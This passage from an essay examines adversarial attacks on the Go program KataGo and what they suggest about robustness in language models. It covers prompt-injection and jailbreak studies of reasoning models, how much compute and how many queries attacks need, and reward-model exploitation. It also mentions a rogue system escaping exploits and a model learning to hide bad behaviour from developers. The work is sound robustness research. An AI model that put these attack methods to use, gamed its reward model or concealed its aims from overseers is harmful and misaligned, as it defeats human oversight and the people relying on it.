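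Three points, two of them from only 50 games each, are too few to support much of an extrapolation. The same calculation would give an even score at about 20 million visits if the true win rate at ten million visits were at the bottom of its confidence interval, and at about 7 billion visits if it were at the top. The drop from 82% to 72% is a difference of five games and could easily be luck.

To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers also increased the number of parallel search threads, from 10 at a million visits to 1,024 at ten million. Using more threads tends to weaken a program for the same number of visits, so the last row may understate how much search helps.

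The adversary was also handicapped, because it had trained against KataGo at no more than 131,072 visits and predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, but Pelrine found that in five of those losses it had made a mistake in a winning position. When the researchers let the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions, in two cases with only 10 simulated visits. If it had won those five games, its score would have been 92%. Some of the apparent benefit of search therefore comes from the adversary's poor predictions.

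Wang and colleagues also tested search on individual positions from ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, using the last position in each game from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of these positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. But these games were against an early version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits. They then took five such positions from games that KataGo had lost to the finished adversary at a million visits. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

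This suggests that the extrapolation is too optimistic. The trend predicts that the adversary would win about 35% of games at a billion visits, so KataGo should save more than half of the games it loses at a million. If it saved them at the last opportunity, its chance of failing in all five positions would have been only about 1 in 70. But a billion visits might instead help KataGo avoid the trap earlier, which this test could not detect.

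### How much search usually helps

Search helps KataGo far more against ordinary opponents. On the Elo scale used for rating players, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Wang and colleagues estimate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 points to an early KataGo network, or roughly 490 points per tenfold increase. In log-odds, that is

$$\frac{490}{400} \times \ln 10 \approx 2.8$$

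which is more than three times the 0.78 measured against the adversary. With ten times as much search as an identical copy of itself, KataGo would win about 94% of games. If search worked as well against the adversary, KataGo would reach an even score at roughly 76,000 visits, not 160 million. The gap between these figures may be somewhat smaller in reality, because search probably helps less in ordinary games too once the number of visits is very high.

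Tseng and colleagues use a similar comparison to define inference-compute robustness. They measure how quickly an agent's win rate rises as it gets more compute per move, both against an adversary and against a copy of the agent whose search stays fixed. None of their defended networks did as well against the strongest adversaries as against a copy of itself.

Between 4,096 and 65,536 visits, the log-odds of winning for the adversary with the bigger ring fell by about 0.71 per tenfold increase in visits against the May 2024 network. The ninth adversary's log-odds fell by 0.57 against the network it had trained to beat, while those of the adversary trained against the December 2023 network fell by 1.3. Repairs to the network therefore did not consistently make search more effective.

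How quickly extra search weakens an attack depends on the attack as well as the victim. Against the final network from the nine rounds, the bamboo-joint adversary's log-odds of winning fell at a rate of more than 5 per tenfold increase in visits between 512 and 4,096 visits. The ninth adversary still often beat the same network at much higher visit counts, so testing only the bamboo-joint adversary would have wrongly suggested that a little more search solves the problem.

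### Why the search misses the refutation

Unlimited search would correct all of KataGo's mistakes, because the search formula's bonus for a neglected move grows with the square root of total visits. But the search may take a very long time to try that move.

Suppose it is the adversary's turn at some fork in KataGo's search, and the winning move looks 0.055 worse than the most natural move. Suppose also that the policy head gives the winning move a probability of 5%. The search spreads its visits so that the two moves have about the same score, which happens when the bonus makes up the difference. If *N* visits reach the fork and *n* of them go through the winning move, then

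$$1.1 \times 0.05 \times \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n} \approx 0.055, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx \sqrt{N}$$

Only about 1,000 of a million visits go through the winning move. If capturing the ring takes several moves that the network underrates to the same degree, each one reduces the number of visits to its square root, so about 32 go through the second move, 6 through the third and 2 through the fourth. Each extra underrated move therefore roughly squares the amount of search KataGo needs.

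A real search does better than this once some visits reach the capture, because those visits change the average results and lead to more visits. The network alone may also recognize the last few moves of a capture. Still, the example shows why a slightly longer trap helps an attacker so much. Wang and colleagues measured how many moves passed between KataGo's last chance to save itself and the capture. The average was 6.4 moves when the early adversary played KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 when the finished adversary played KataGo at ten million. A deeper search probably lets KataGo escape some shorter traps, which would raise the second average, but the researchers argue this effect is small because the adversary still wins most of the games.

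### Longer reasoning in language models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested whether writing more steps makes a model harder to attack. The tests used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models that much stronger ones have since replaced.

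In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack filled the space with dozens of fake examples. Another used a second language model that made up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Attacks hidden in web pages also mostly failed once the model had enough time. The researchers had not trained the models against any of these attacks.

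This result is much better than KataGo's, probably because the rule the model needs is in its instructions, so reasoning for longer gives it more chances to find and apply the rule. KataGo's search, however, mostly applies the same network to more positions. If the network misjudges rings, the search keeps getting the same wrong answer until it happens to reach a capture.

Longer reasoning did not help when the rule was vague. The researchers asked an attacking model to obtain information related to a harmful request, using any wording. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the defending model reasoned. Often it removed the harmful intent from the request, so answering no longer clearly broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues blame the grading method more than the model. That seems fair, and it makes these cases a poor comparison with Go, where nobody disputes whether KataGo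 lost its ring of stones.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. Each successful attack took an average of 11 attempts at the lowest level, between 15 and 17 at the three middle levels, and nearly 23 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level, 30% at the second, and about 20% at the top three. More reasoning made the model usefully harder to attack, but some attacks still succeeded at every level.

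More reasoning also did not always help in individual cases. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The researchers think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker could cause deliberately. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less, and one prompt did this well against o1-mini but less well against o1-preview. Go players, by contrast, can't change how many visits KataGo makes.

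Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 openly available models. (Tong Wu, the lead author, is not KataGo's David Wu.) They varied the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. The log-odds of a successful attack fell by about 0.78 for each tenfold increase in the limit, the same as the figure for KataGo. The match means little, because tokens and visits are different units and these attacks came from a fixed collection, whereas the Go adversary had trained against its victim. Longer reasoning made almost no difference for harmful requests.

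The benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the forbidden content appeared anywhere in the reasoning. One model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning limit rose. They explain that every extra token is another chance for forbidden content to appear. The risk accumulates as it does over repeated attacks on an agent. If the chance is one in 10,000 per token, the total risk is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The harm depends on what the attacker can do with the reasoning. A secret key leaks if someone can read the reasoning, but a planted instruction may do no harm if the model rejects it before answering. KataGo doesn't have this problem, because a bad move in its search does no harm unless KataGo plays it.

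*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra compute at decision time helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already robust gained the most. Less robust models also gained when the attacker could make only small changes, which kept the inputs closer to what the models had seen. This favours the coverage argument, since it suggests that extra compute builds on good training but can't replace it. The results from Go don't clearly support this, however, because KataGo's repaired networks did not consistently gain more from search than the original did.

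### Larger networks

A larger network can store more and does more computing per input. In Go, the evidence about size is mostly indirect. Wang and colleagues tried crude attacks on a KataGo network with 20 blocks of layers, from about a quarter of the way through training. Without search, it lost every game to an opponent playing random moves. The later 40-block network lost at most 45% of games to any of the crude attacks. Most of these losses seem to come from the passing exploit, since versions of both networks patched against it almost never lost to such attacks. The later network still misjudged rings, and its size may not explain the improvement, because it had also trained for much longer.

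Language models allow a better comparison because developers release the same design in many sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used ten models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and several from the newer Qwen2.5 family. They trained most of these models to sort text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. An attacker then tried to change a model's answer by adding a few tokens to the end of a text it had sorted correctly.

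Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably make it harder to fool. When the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the main attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But when the task was to detect spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Zaremba and colleagues quote an earlier version of the paper, which described larger models as "modestly more robust on most tasks", though not reliably so.

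Size helped more when the researchers also trained the models on attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to become equally robust, and they were often better at resisting a kind of attack they had not trained on. However, they needed more compute overall, because a larger model uses more compute on each example. These results support part of the coverage argument, since size helped most clearly when training included the relevant cases. They also give some support to the view that a network can replace a faulty rule, because the larger models did more than memorise the attacks they had seen.

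More recent work suggests the same. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on attacks meant to make them answer harmful requests. Attacking the larger models took more compute, but they were not correspondingly harder to break, and the effect of size varied between attacks. All three are much smaller than the strongest models in use today.

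Researchers have trained image classifiers on attacks at a larger scale. Zaremba and colleagues describe a 2024 classifier with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples. It labelled 83.9% of ordinary images correctly and 71% after an attacker had made tiny changes to them. The second figure was more than ten percentage points better than earlier work, but the attacker still changed the answer on about 15% of the images the classifier would have got right. By the isoperimetry theorem's rough estimate, a robust classifier for such images needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than this one has. Howe and colleagues cite two studies that fitted scaling laws for robust image classifiers, and both Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) concluded that scale alone is not a full solution.

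### Who pays for the extra compute

An agent that becomes harder to attack as it grows may still fall behind if attackers need little compute to respond. In Go, KataGo must spend compute on a deeper search at every move of every game, while the attacker does most of its training once. At ten million visits, KataGo used roughly 30,000 times as much compute per move as the adversary, estimated from the sizes of their networks, and still lost 72% of the games.

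Further training of the adversary can offset a large increase in KataGo's search. After about 750 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 64.6% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and after about 1,206 it won 94%. If each tenfold increase in search lowers the adversary's log-odds of winning by 0.78, KataGo would need nearly 600 times as much search to undo that gain. This estimate combines the adversary's fastest period of learning with a slope measured later, so it doesn't show how training and search trade off in general. A further 1,017 GPU-days raised the win rate at 4,096 visits by less than two percentage points, although much of that training was against deeper search.

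Deeper search does increase the compute an attacker needs, because the adversary has to train against it. When Tseng and colleagues gave the final network from the nine rounds four times as many visits (1,024), the bamboo-joint adversary needed slightly more than four times as much compute. If the compute needed for an attack always grew in proportion to search, a defender could eventually search deeply enough to stop any attacker with a fixed compute budget, but the defender's own compute would grow by the same multiple on every move.

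Howe and colleagues measured the balance for language models by comparing how much compute went into training a model on attacks with how much an attacker then needed to succeed 2% of the time. Suppose the attacker's cost *A* grows with the defender's spending *D* as

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

If the compute needed for an attack scales with the defender's compute to the power *s*, then at *s* = 0.5 a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. In the experiments on spam, *s* was below 1 for every model size, so attackers gained whenever both sides doubled their compute. But for a given amount of defence compute, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continued, attacking sufficiently large models would eventually take more compute than defending them. The attacker's main method also has to run separately on each text, whereas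 the Go adversary can reuse what it learned in every game.

The best support for the bounded-agent view is that attackers have so far kept up with larger and slower agents while using less compute, but this doesn't show that they always will. When the rules were clear, the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's models fell almost to zero as the models reasoned more. That is hard to reconcile with the view that every bounded agent keeps such gaps, unless better attacks later reopen them.

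One argument for blaming a faulty rule is that extra compute can repeat a judgement without checking it. KataGo made a billion visits without finding moves that an amateur could find, while a language model with a few thousand tokens could often reread its instructions and correct itself. Researchers could test this in Go by giving KataGo a separate routine, much like its existing one for ladders, that plays out the fight around any large group until the group is captured or safe. If KataGo then saved its ring-shaped groups at 4,096 visits, the main obstacle would have been how it used its compute rather than how much it had.

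## What each view predicts for generally trained superhuman systems

KataGo is on average far better at Go than people, but it has an error that weaker players can foresee and exploit. Forecasters often treat AI that is this much better than people as an ideal agent with no such errors. They have to decide whether a generally trained system, which learns from broad data and many tasks, would be any closer to that ideal.

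### Efficiency relative to humans

The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defined this ideal precisely in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is efficient relative to you, within some domain, if its beliefs and plans never contain a real error that you can systematically predict. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. If you think of a better way to achieve its goals than the plan you expected it to follow, you should conclude that it won't follow that plan, or that you have misjudged one of the two plans.

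Yudkowsky's main analogy for a superintelligence is short-term share prices. If people could reliably foresee that a share would rise 10% next month, they would buy it now and the price would rise at once. Prices can still be wrong, but people can't reliably predict in which direction. He expects a superintelligence's errors to be similarly unpredictable, because it could use any reasoning that lets a person predict an error to correct for that error.

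He acknowledges that no known agent makes plans that are efficient relative to all humans, except in very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. Even a chess program far stronger than any person may sometimes play a move that looks like a mistake and is one. But he thinks an ordinary player should treat a chess program as efficient relative to themselves, because it won't make any mistake they could recognize as one.

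The same advice would be wrong in Go. Anyone who knows the cyclic attack can predict that KataGo will fail to defend its ring of stones until it is too late. According to one reply below Yudkowsky's text, a program that isn't efficient at chess can't be superhuman at it. KataGo is a counterexample to the equivalent claim about Go.

This is a counterexample in only one domain, and KataGo lacks the abilities Yudkowsky's argument relies on. It can't read an explanation of the attack and correct itself. Share prices adjust because the people who exploit an error also move the price, but a frozen copy of KataGo doesn't change after a loss. A generally trained system could at least read about its own weaknesses. That might be enough where the correct rule is clear, as it largely was when reasoning models had more time to follow explicit instructions.

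Efficiency also depends on what the observer knows. Before 2022, an amateur who thought KataGo had blundered was almost always wrong. That is still true in ordinary games, but it is no longer a safe assumption once an opponent has searched for positions that KataGo misjudges. It therefore seems reasonable to treat a superhuman system as efficient when nobody has chosen its situation to defeat it, but not when an attacker has had time to study it.

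Another commenter objected that few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency. A system that is smarter than people in some ways can already be valuable or dangerous, and the safety problem doesn't change in any special way when the system becomes smarter in every way. This seems right, since a blind spot makes a system less dangerous only to people who know about it and have a chance to use it.

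### Where the three views differ

The three explanations of KataGo's failure lead to different forecasts for generally trained systems.

| Question | Narrow self-play is to blame | Every bounded agent keeps gaps | The network learned a faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will they have serious gaps? | Mainly in skills they learned from narrow data | Yes, all of them | Yes, wherever a simple wrong rule fits nearly all the data |
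| Will different systems share gaps? | Yes, if their training leaves out the same cases | Some will, but the view doesn't say which | Yes, if their designs favour the same wrong rule |
| Will broader training remove them? | Mostly | No, others will remain | Only if the new data make the wrong rule costly |
| How will the cost of finding a new gap change? | It will rise steadily as coverage improves | It will stay roughly the same share of training compute | It will stay low, then jump for a whole family of attacks once the network learns the right rule |

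Whether systems share gaps matters because developers often use one model to check another. Suppose an attack fools each of two models 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, it fools both once in 10,000 attempts, but if they fail in exactly the same cases, the second model adds no protection. Go has examples of both shared and individual gaps. Independently trained programs misjudge rings, but Wang and colleagues found that an adversary that could beat an early KataGo network did poorly against later ones.

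*Reinforcement Learning* also provides some new evidence about broader training. It describes agents for a two-player fighting game that trained against a varied pool of opponents, using methods such as PSRO and leagues. Almost all of these agents were harder to exploit than the single-player model they started from. However, a newly trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against every one of them, and people could beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment. Someone who blames narrow training could reply that a pool of related agents is still narrow. The results also don't show that these agents were superhuman, so they may have lost partly because they weren't very good.

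A repair can even create a gap. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, they also stopped it from passing in a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones. One adversary learned to set up these standoffs and beat the patched program, although it lost to the unpatched one. This gap came from a hand-written rule rather than training, so it isn't evidence for any of the three views. But developers also add filters and fixed rules to language models, and these can fail in ways the model alone would not.

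Gaps might become easier or harder to find for reasons unrelated to their cause. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) is a research agenda from FAR.AI, where several of the attack's researchers worked. It treats the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a much weaker standard than efficiency, because a system could meet it even if people could always trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade.

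The agenda considers whether researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms the economy, afterwards, or never. Once much of the economy depends on AI, defenders would have far more money and could automate some of their research, but so could attackers. Cryptography gives some reason to think that defenders could win. For decades, people kept breaking new ciphers, including the Data Encryption Standard, which dates from 1975 and was broken in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has so far held up despite intense scrutiny. The analogy is loose, though, because a cipher is a short procedure that people designed to resist attack, whereas a large network contains rules that nobody chose or has fully examined.

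### What the attack on KataGo required

The adversary trained against a frozen victim, with no limit on queries and access to the result of every game. It played about a million training games. If it made 100 moves per game and queried KataGo's network 300 times per move, it made about 30 billion queries, not counting the victim's own search.

Wang and colleagues point out that the victim is usually frozen, since developers normally deploy a model without changing its weights. If the developers also publish the weights, an attacker can run a private copy and query it without limit. The Go attackers allowed themselves less access, because they did not use KataGo's weights.

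A model is harder to attack when attackers can reach it only through its developer's servers. At 100 queries a second, 30 billion queries would take nearly ten years. An attacker with a thousand accounts could make them in about three and a half days, if the developer didn't notice. One participant in the online discussion of the KataGo attack doubted that a developer would notice, given how much text so many users already send. An attacker could also develop the attack on a similar model with public weights. The adversary trained against KataGo, for example, also won a few games against Leela Zero.

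The win signal depends on the attacker's goal. If the goal is to make an agent send a password to a certain address, the attacker knows when it has worked. If the goal is to make a model give slightly worse investment advice, success may be impossible to detect. The Go adversary could also learn from its defeats, because it was trained to predict details of each game, such as who would own each point. A refusal from a language model may reveal much less. The adversary also faced no penalty for losing, while a failed attack on a bank's agent might lead the bank to block the attacker.

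A system that keeps learning would not be a fixed target. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the system under attack as the attacker learns, or that track past queries to detect an attack. The FAR.AI agenda warns that continued learning gives attackers some influence over the system's training data. Attackers might then be able to teach the system an error if they can't find an existing one.

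The participant who doubted that developers would notice also argued that these conditions favour dangerous systems over safe ones. People might keep using one model because they had tested it thoroughly and trusted it. An attacker could search a copy of that model for an exploit for as long as necessary, and the exploit might need to work only once. A rogue system that regularly trained larger successors would mostly escape old exploits, and nobody could force it to keep the same model long enough for a long attack. Developers could also keep replacing their models or use several different ones, but they would have to pay for this and make sure that every new model was safe.

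The results from Go support only part of this argument. KataGo's later networks resisted the original adversary, but one attack on the May 2024 network needed only 293 GPU-days of extra training, or about three days on 100 GPUs. Frequent retraining would therefore help little if the attacker could get a copy of each new version, so secrecy matters as much as retraining. Any system whose weights were secret and changed often would be hard to attack, whether it was a rogue system or a developer's model.

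Blind spots in misaligned systems might also be useful to people. In a related discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI-safety researcher, pointed out that testers might trick such a system into revealing that it had already hacked a server. Gleave agreed but thought the opportunity might be brief, because a system capable enough to be dangerous might soon be able to repair its own weaknesses.

### What an attack might cost

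Compute gives one rough way to estimate how hard such an attack would be. Suppose training a future model takes 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic in a neural network. Many of the successful attacks on Go programs took between 5% and 14% of the victim's training compute. At the same rates, an attack on this model would take between

$$0.05 \times 5 \times 10^{26} = 2.5 \times 10^{25} \quad \text{and} \quad 0.14 \times 5 \times 10^{26} = 7 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

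OpenAI has not published the compute it used to train GPT-4, but a common outside estimate is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By that estimate, finding one exploit would take more compute than training GPT-4 did. Even the attack that needs less compute would take about 2,000 years on a processor that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Only governments, large companies and other well-funded groups could therefore attempt it.

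However, these percentages are a poor guide, even in Go. The passing exploit took only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. At that rate, an attack on the future model would take 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Tseng and colleagues also use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues did, which lowers the 14% figure for the original cyclic attack to 10%. All these figures are upper limits on the compute an attack needs.

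The percentages also have no clear meaning outside symmetrical games. Tseng and colleagues point out that an attacker with a Go program's weights can win half its games without any training, by using a copy of the program to play against the original. Running a copy of a language model, however, does not by itself make the original reveal a password.

For a language model, it makes more sense to count how much text an attacker has to run through it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about 2. If a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, and an attack runs it on *T* tokens, the attack's share of the training compute is about

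$$\frac{2NT}{6ND} = \frac{T}{3D}$$

Suppose the model was trained on 30 trillion tokens. An attack using 5% of its training compute would run 4.5 trillion tokens through it. But when Zaremba and colleagues had people attack o1-preview, each success took an average of about 23 attempts, even at the highest level of reasoning. If each attempt used 10,000 tokens, a success would take about 230,000 tokens, roughly 20 million times fewer than 4.5 trillion. The two kinds of attack are not equally hard, because those people were trying to obtain forbidden answers from a much weaker model. The token count also leaves out the people's time and skill. Still, when people can find weaknesses by hand, an estimate based on Go could be very far from what an attack actually requires.

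Automated methods that need no training, such as MADRID in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, can also take much less compute than training an adversary. Once someone has found an exploit, other people can often use it with almost no effort. Gleave and colleagues, for example, link to a video that teaches the cyclic attack.

People disagree about whether anyone could have found the cyclic attack by hand. One participant in the online discussion thought that a group of players would have included it among their best 1,000 ideas for confusing a Go program. If each idea took one player a week to test, 100 good players could test them all in ten weeks. That is about 20 years of work, which is a lot for hobbyists, but a government could easily fund it.

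The participant who had worried about frozen models was doubtful, since many enthusiasts would have liked to find such a trick and none had. He also argued that people tend to look for software bugs in the same places, while automated searches find bugs that every human reviewer missed. On the day he wrote, a researcher had announced a serious flaw in AMD processors, found with a slightly modified version of a standard automated technique. But the years without a discovery are weak evidence about what an organised search would find, since nobody seems to have tried one.

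### Whether exploitable reward models are dangerous

A language model in training can exploit its reward model much as the adversary exploited KataGo. In its agenda, FAR.AI extends this concern to any AI system that helps train or check another. It rates the risk as high when the helper's judgements directly reward the main system, and lower when the helper only inspects the main system after training, because the main system then has less opportunity to learn to fool the helper.

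In 2023, Greenblatt and Gleave debated how much exploitable reward models matter. Greenblatt thought they mainly meant that developers needed more human ratings. He argued that a reward model only has to be roughly right about the answers the language model currently gives. Larger models already seemed to need fewer ratings to learn the same thing, and developers had strong commercial reasons to reduce the number further. If the process failed, he expected a less useful product, not a dangerous one.

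Even for tasks that people can judge, Gleave thought the number of ratings needed might grow exponentially instead of linearly. For example, suppose a reward model's mistakes depend on 20 features of an answer, each present or absent. The model needs only 20 corrections if each one teaches it how to treat one feature, but 2^20, or about a million, if each one covers only one combination of features.

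KataGo's repairs looked more like the case where repair takes a lot of compute, but most of the compute in the nine rounds of attack and defence went on finding the attacks. When developers train a language model on human feedback, the model finds exploits as it learns, so finding them takes almost no extra compute. For tasks that people can judge, the evidence from Go therefore seems to support Greenblatt's view.

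Their disagreement is harder to resolve for superhuman systems. Gleave expected that a model would need a lot of additional training to do much better than the people in its training data. Developers might be unable to collect human ratings fast enough to correct the reward model before the model exploited it. Greenblatt questioned whether so much training would be necessary. A model may have to be smarter than the people who wrote its training text to predict that text well, so a little training might be enough to bring out superhuman abilities it already has.

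Some work will also be too complex for people to judge. Greenblatt agreed that human raters must not be fooled, but regarded this as a separate problem from the reliability of the reward model. Developers hope to address it by having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Greenblatt thought his argument applied to these methods too, whereas Gleave thought the argument would fail for them, because a person who can't judge an answer can't supply the correction. Gleave seems right, unless the person can at least tell which answers they can't judge.

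They also disagreed about what happens once training has rewarded bad behaviour for a while. Gleave worried that part of the model might come to work against its developers, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide instead of removing it. Greenblatt doubted that occasional exploits would have much effect on a model's general behaviour. Neither offered direct evidence, and frozen Go programs can't provide any.

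Gleave suggested a procedure that would avoid the problem. Developers would train the language model against the current reward model, collect human ratings of its answers, and update the reward model. They would then return the language model to its earlier state and train it again, repeating this until people approved of the results. The final model would never have learned from the rewards that people rejected. The extra time compared with ordinary training would help show how much an exploitable reward model slows developers down. If the difference were small, Greenblatt's view would look much stronger.

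Greenblatt also pointed to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected this would hide the problem, because the method starts from the same mathematical objective. He thought making AI systems fully robust was probably intractable, and was more interested in training methods that still work when some of the systems involved are exploitable.

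### How much the result should change a forecast

Gleave later wished he had surveyed the people he told about the project. About half had thought such a weakness very unlikely, and the rest had thought it obvious. A record of their forecasts would have shown how surprising the result was.

A simple calculation gives some idea. Suppose the doubters gave the attack a 5% chance of success and the others gave it 95%, and that a forecaster initially trusted both groups equally. After the attack succeeded, the forecaster's trust in the second group should have risen to

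$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.95$$

If both groups made the same forecasts about a similar attack on another Go program, the forecaster's estimate would rise from 50% to about 91%. Generally trained systems may be too different for the result to carry over. If the forecaster gave it an even chance of carrying over, and would otherwise stay at 50%, the estimate for such a system would be about 70%. The figures are invented, but they show that the forecast depends heavily on how closely these systems resemble Go programs, a main point of disagreement among the three views.

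Gleave already expected a weakness, so the experiments mainly lowered his expectations of how much scale would improve robustness, although he knew of evidence that more training data made image classifiers harder to fool. He also suspected that nearly all researchers would accept that machine-learning systems can be fooled, and that they disagree more about whether to design every system as though someone were already looking for its weaknesses.
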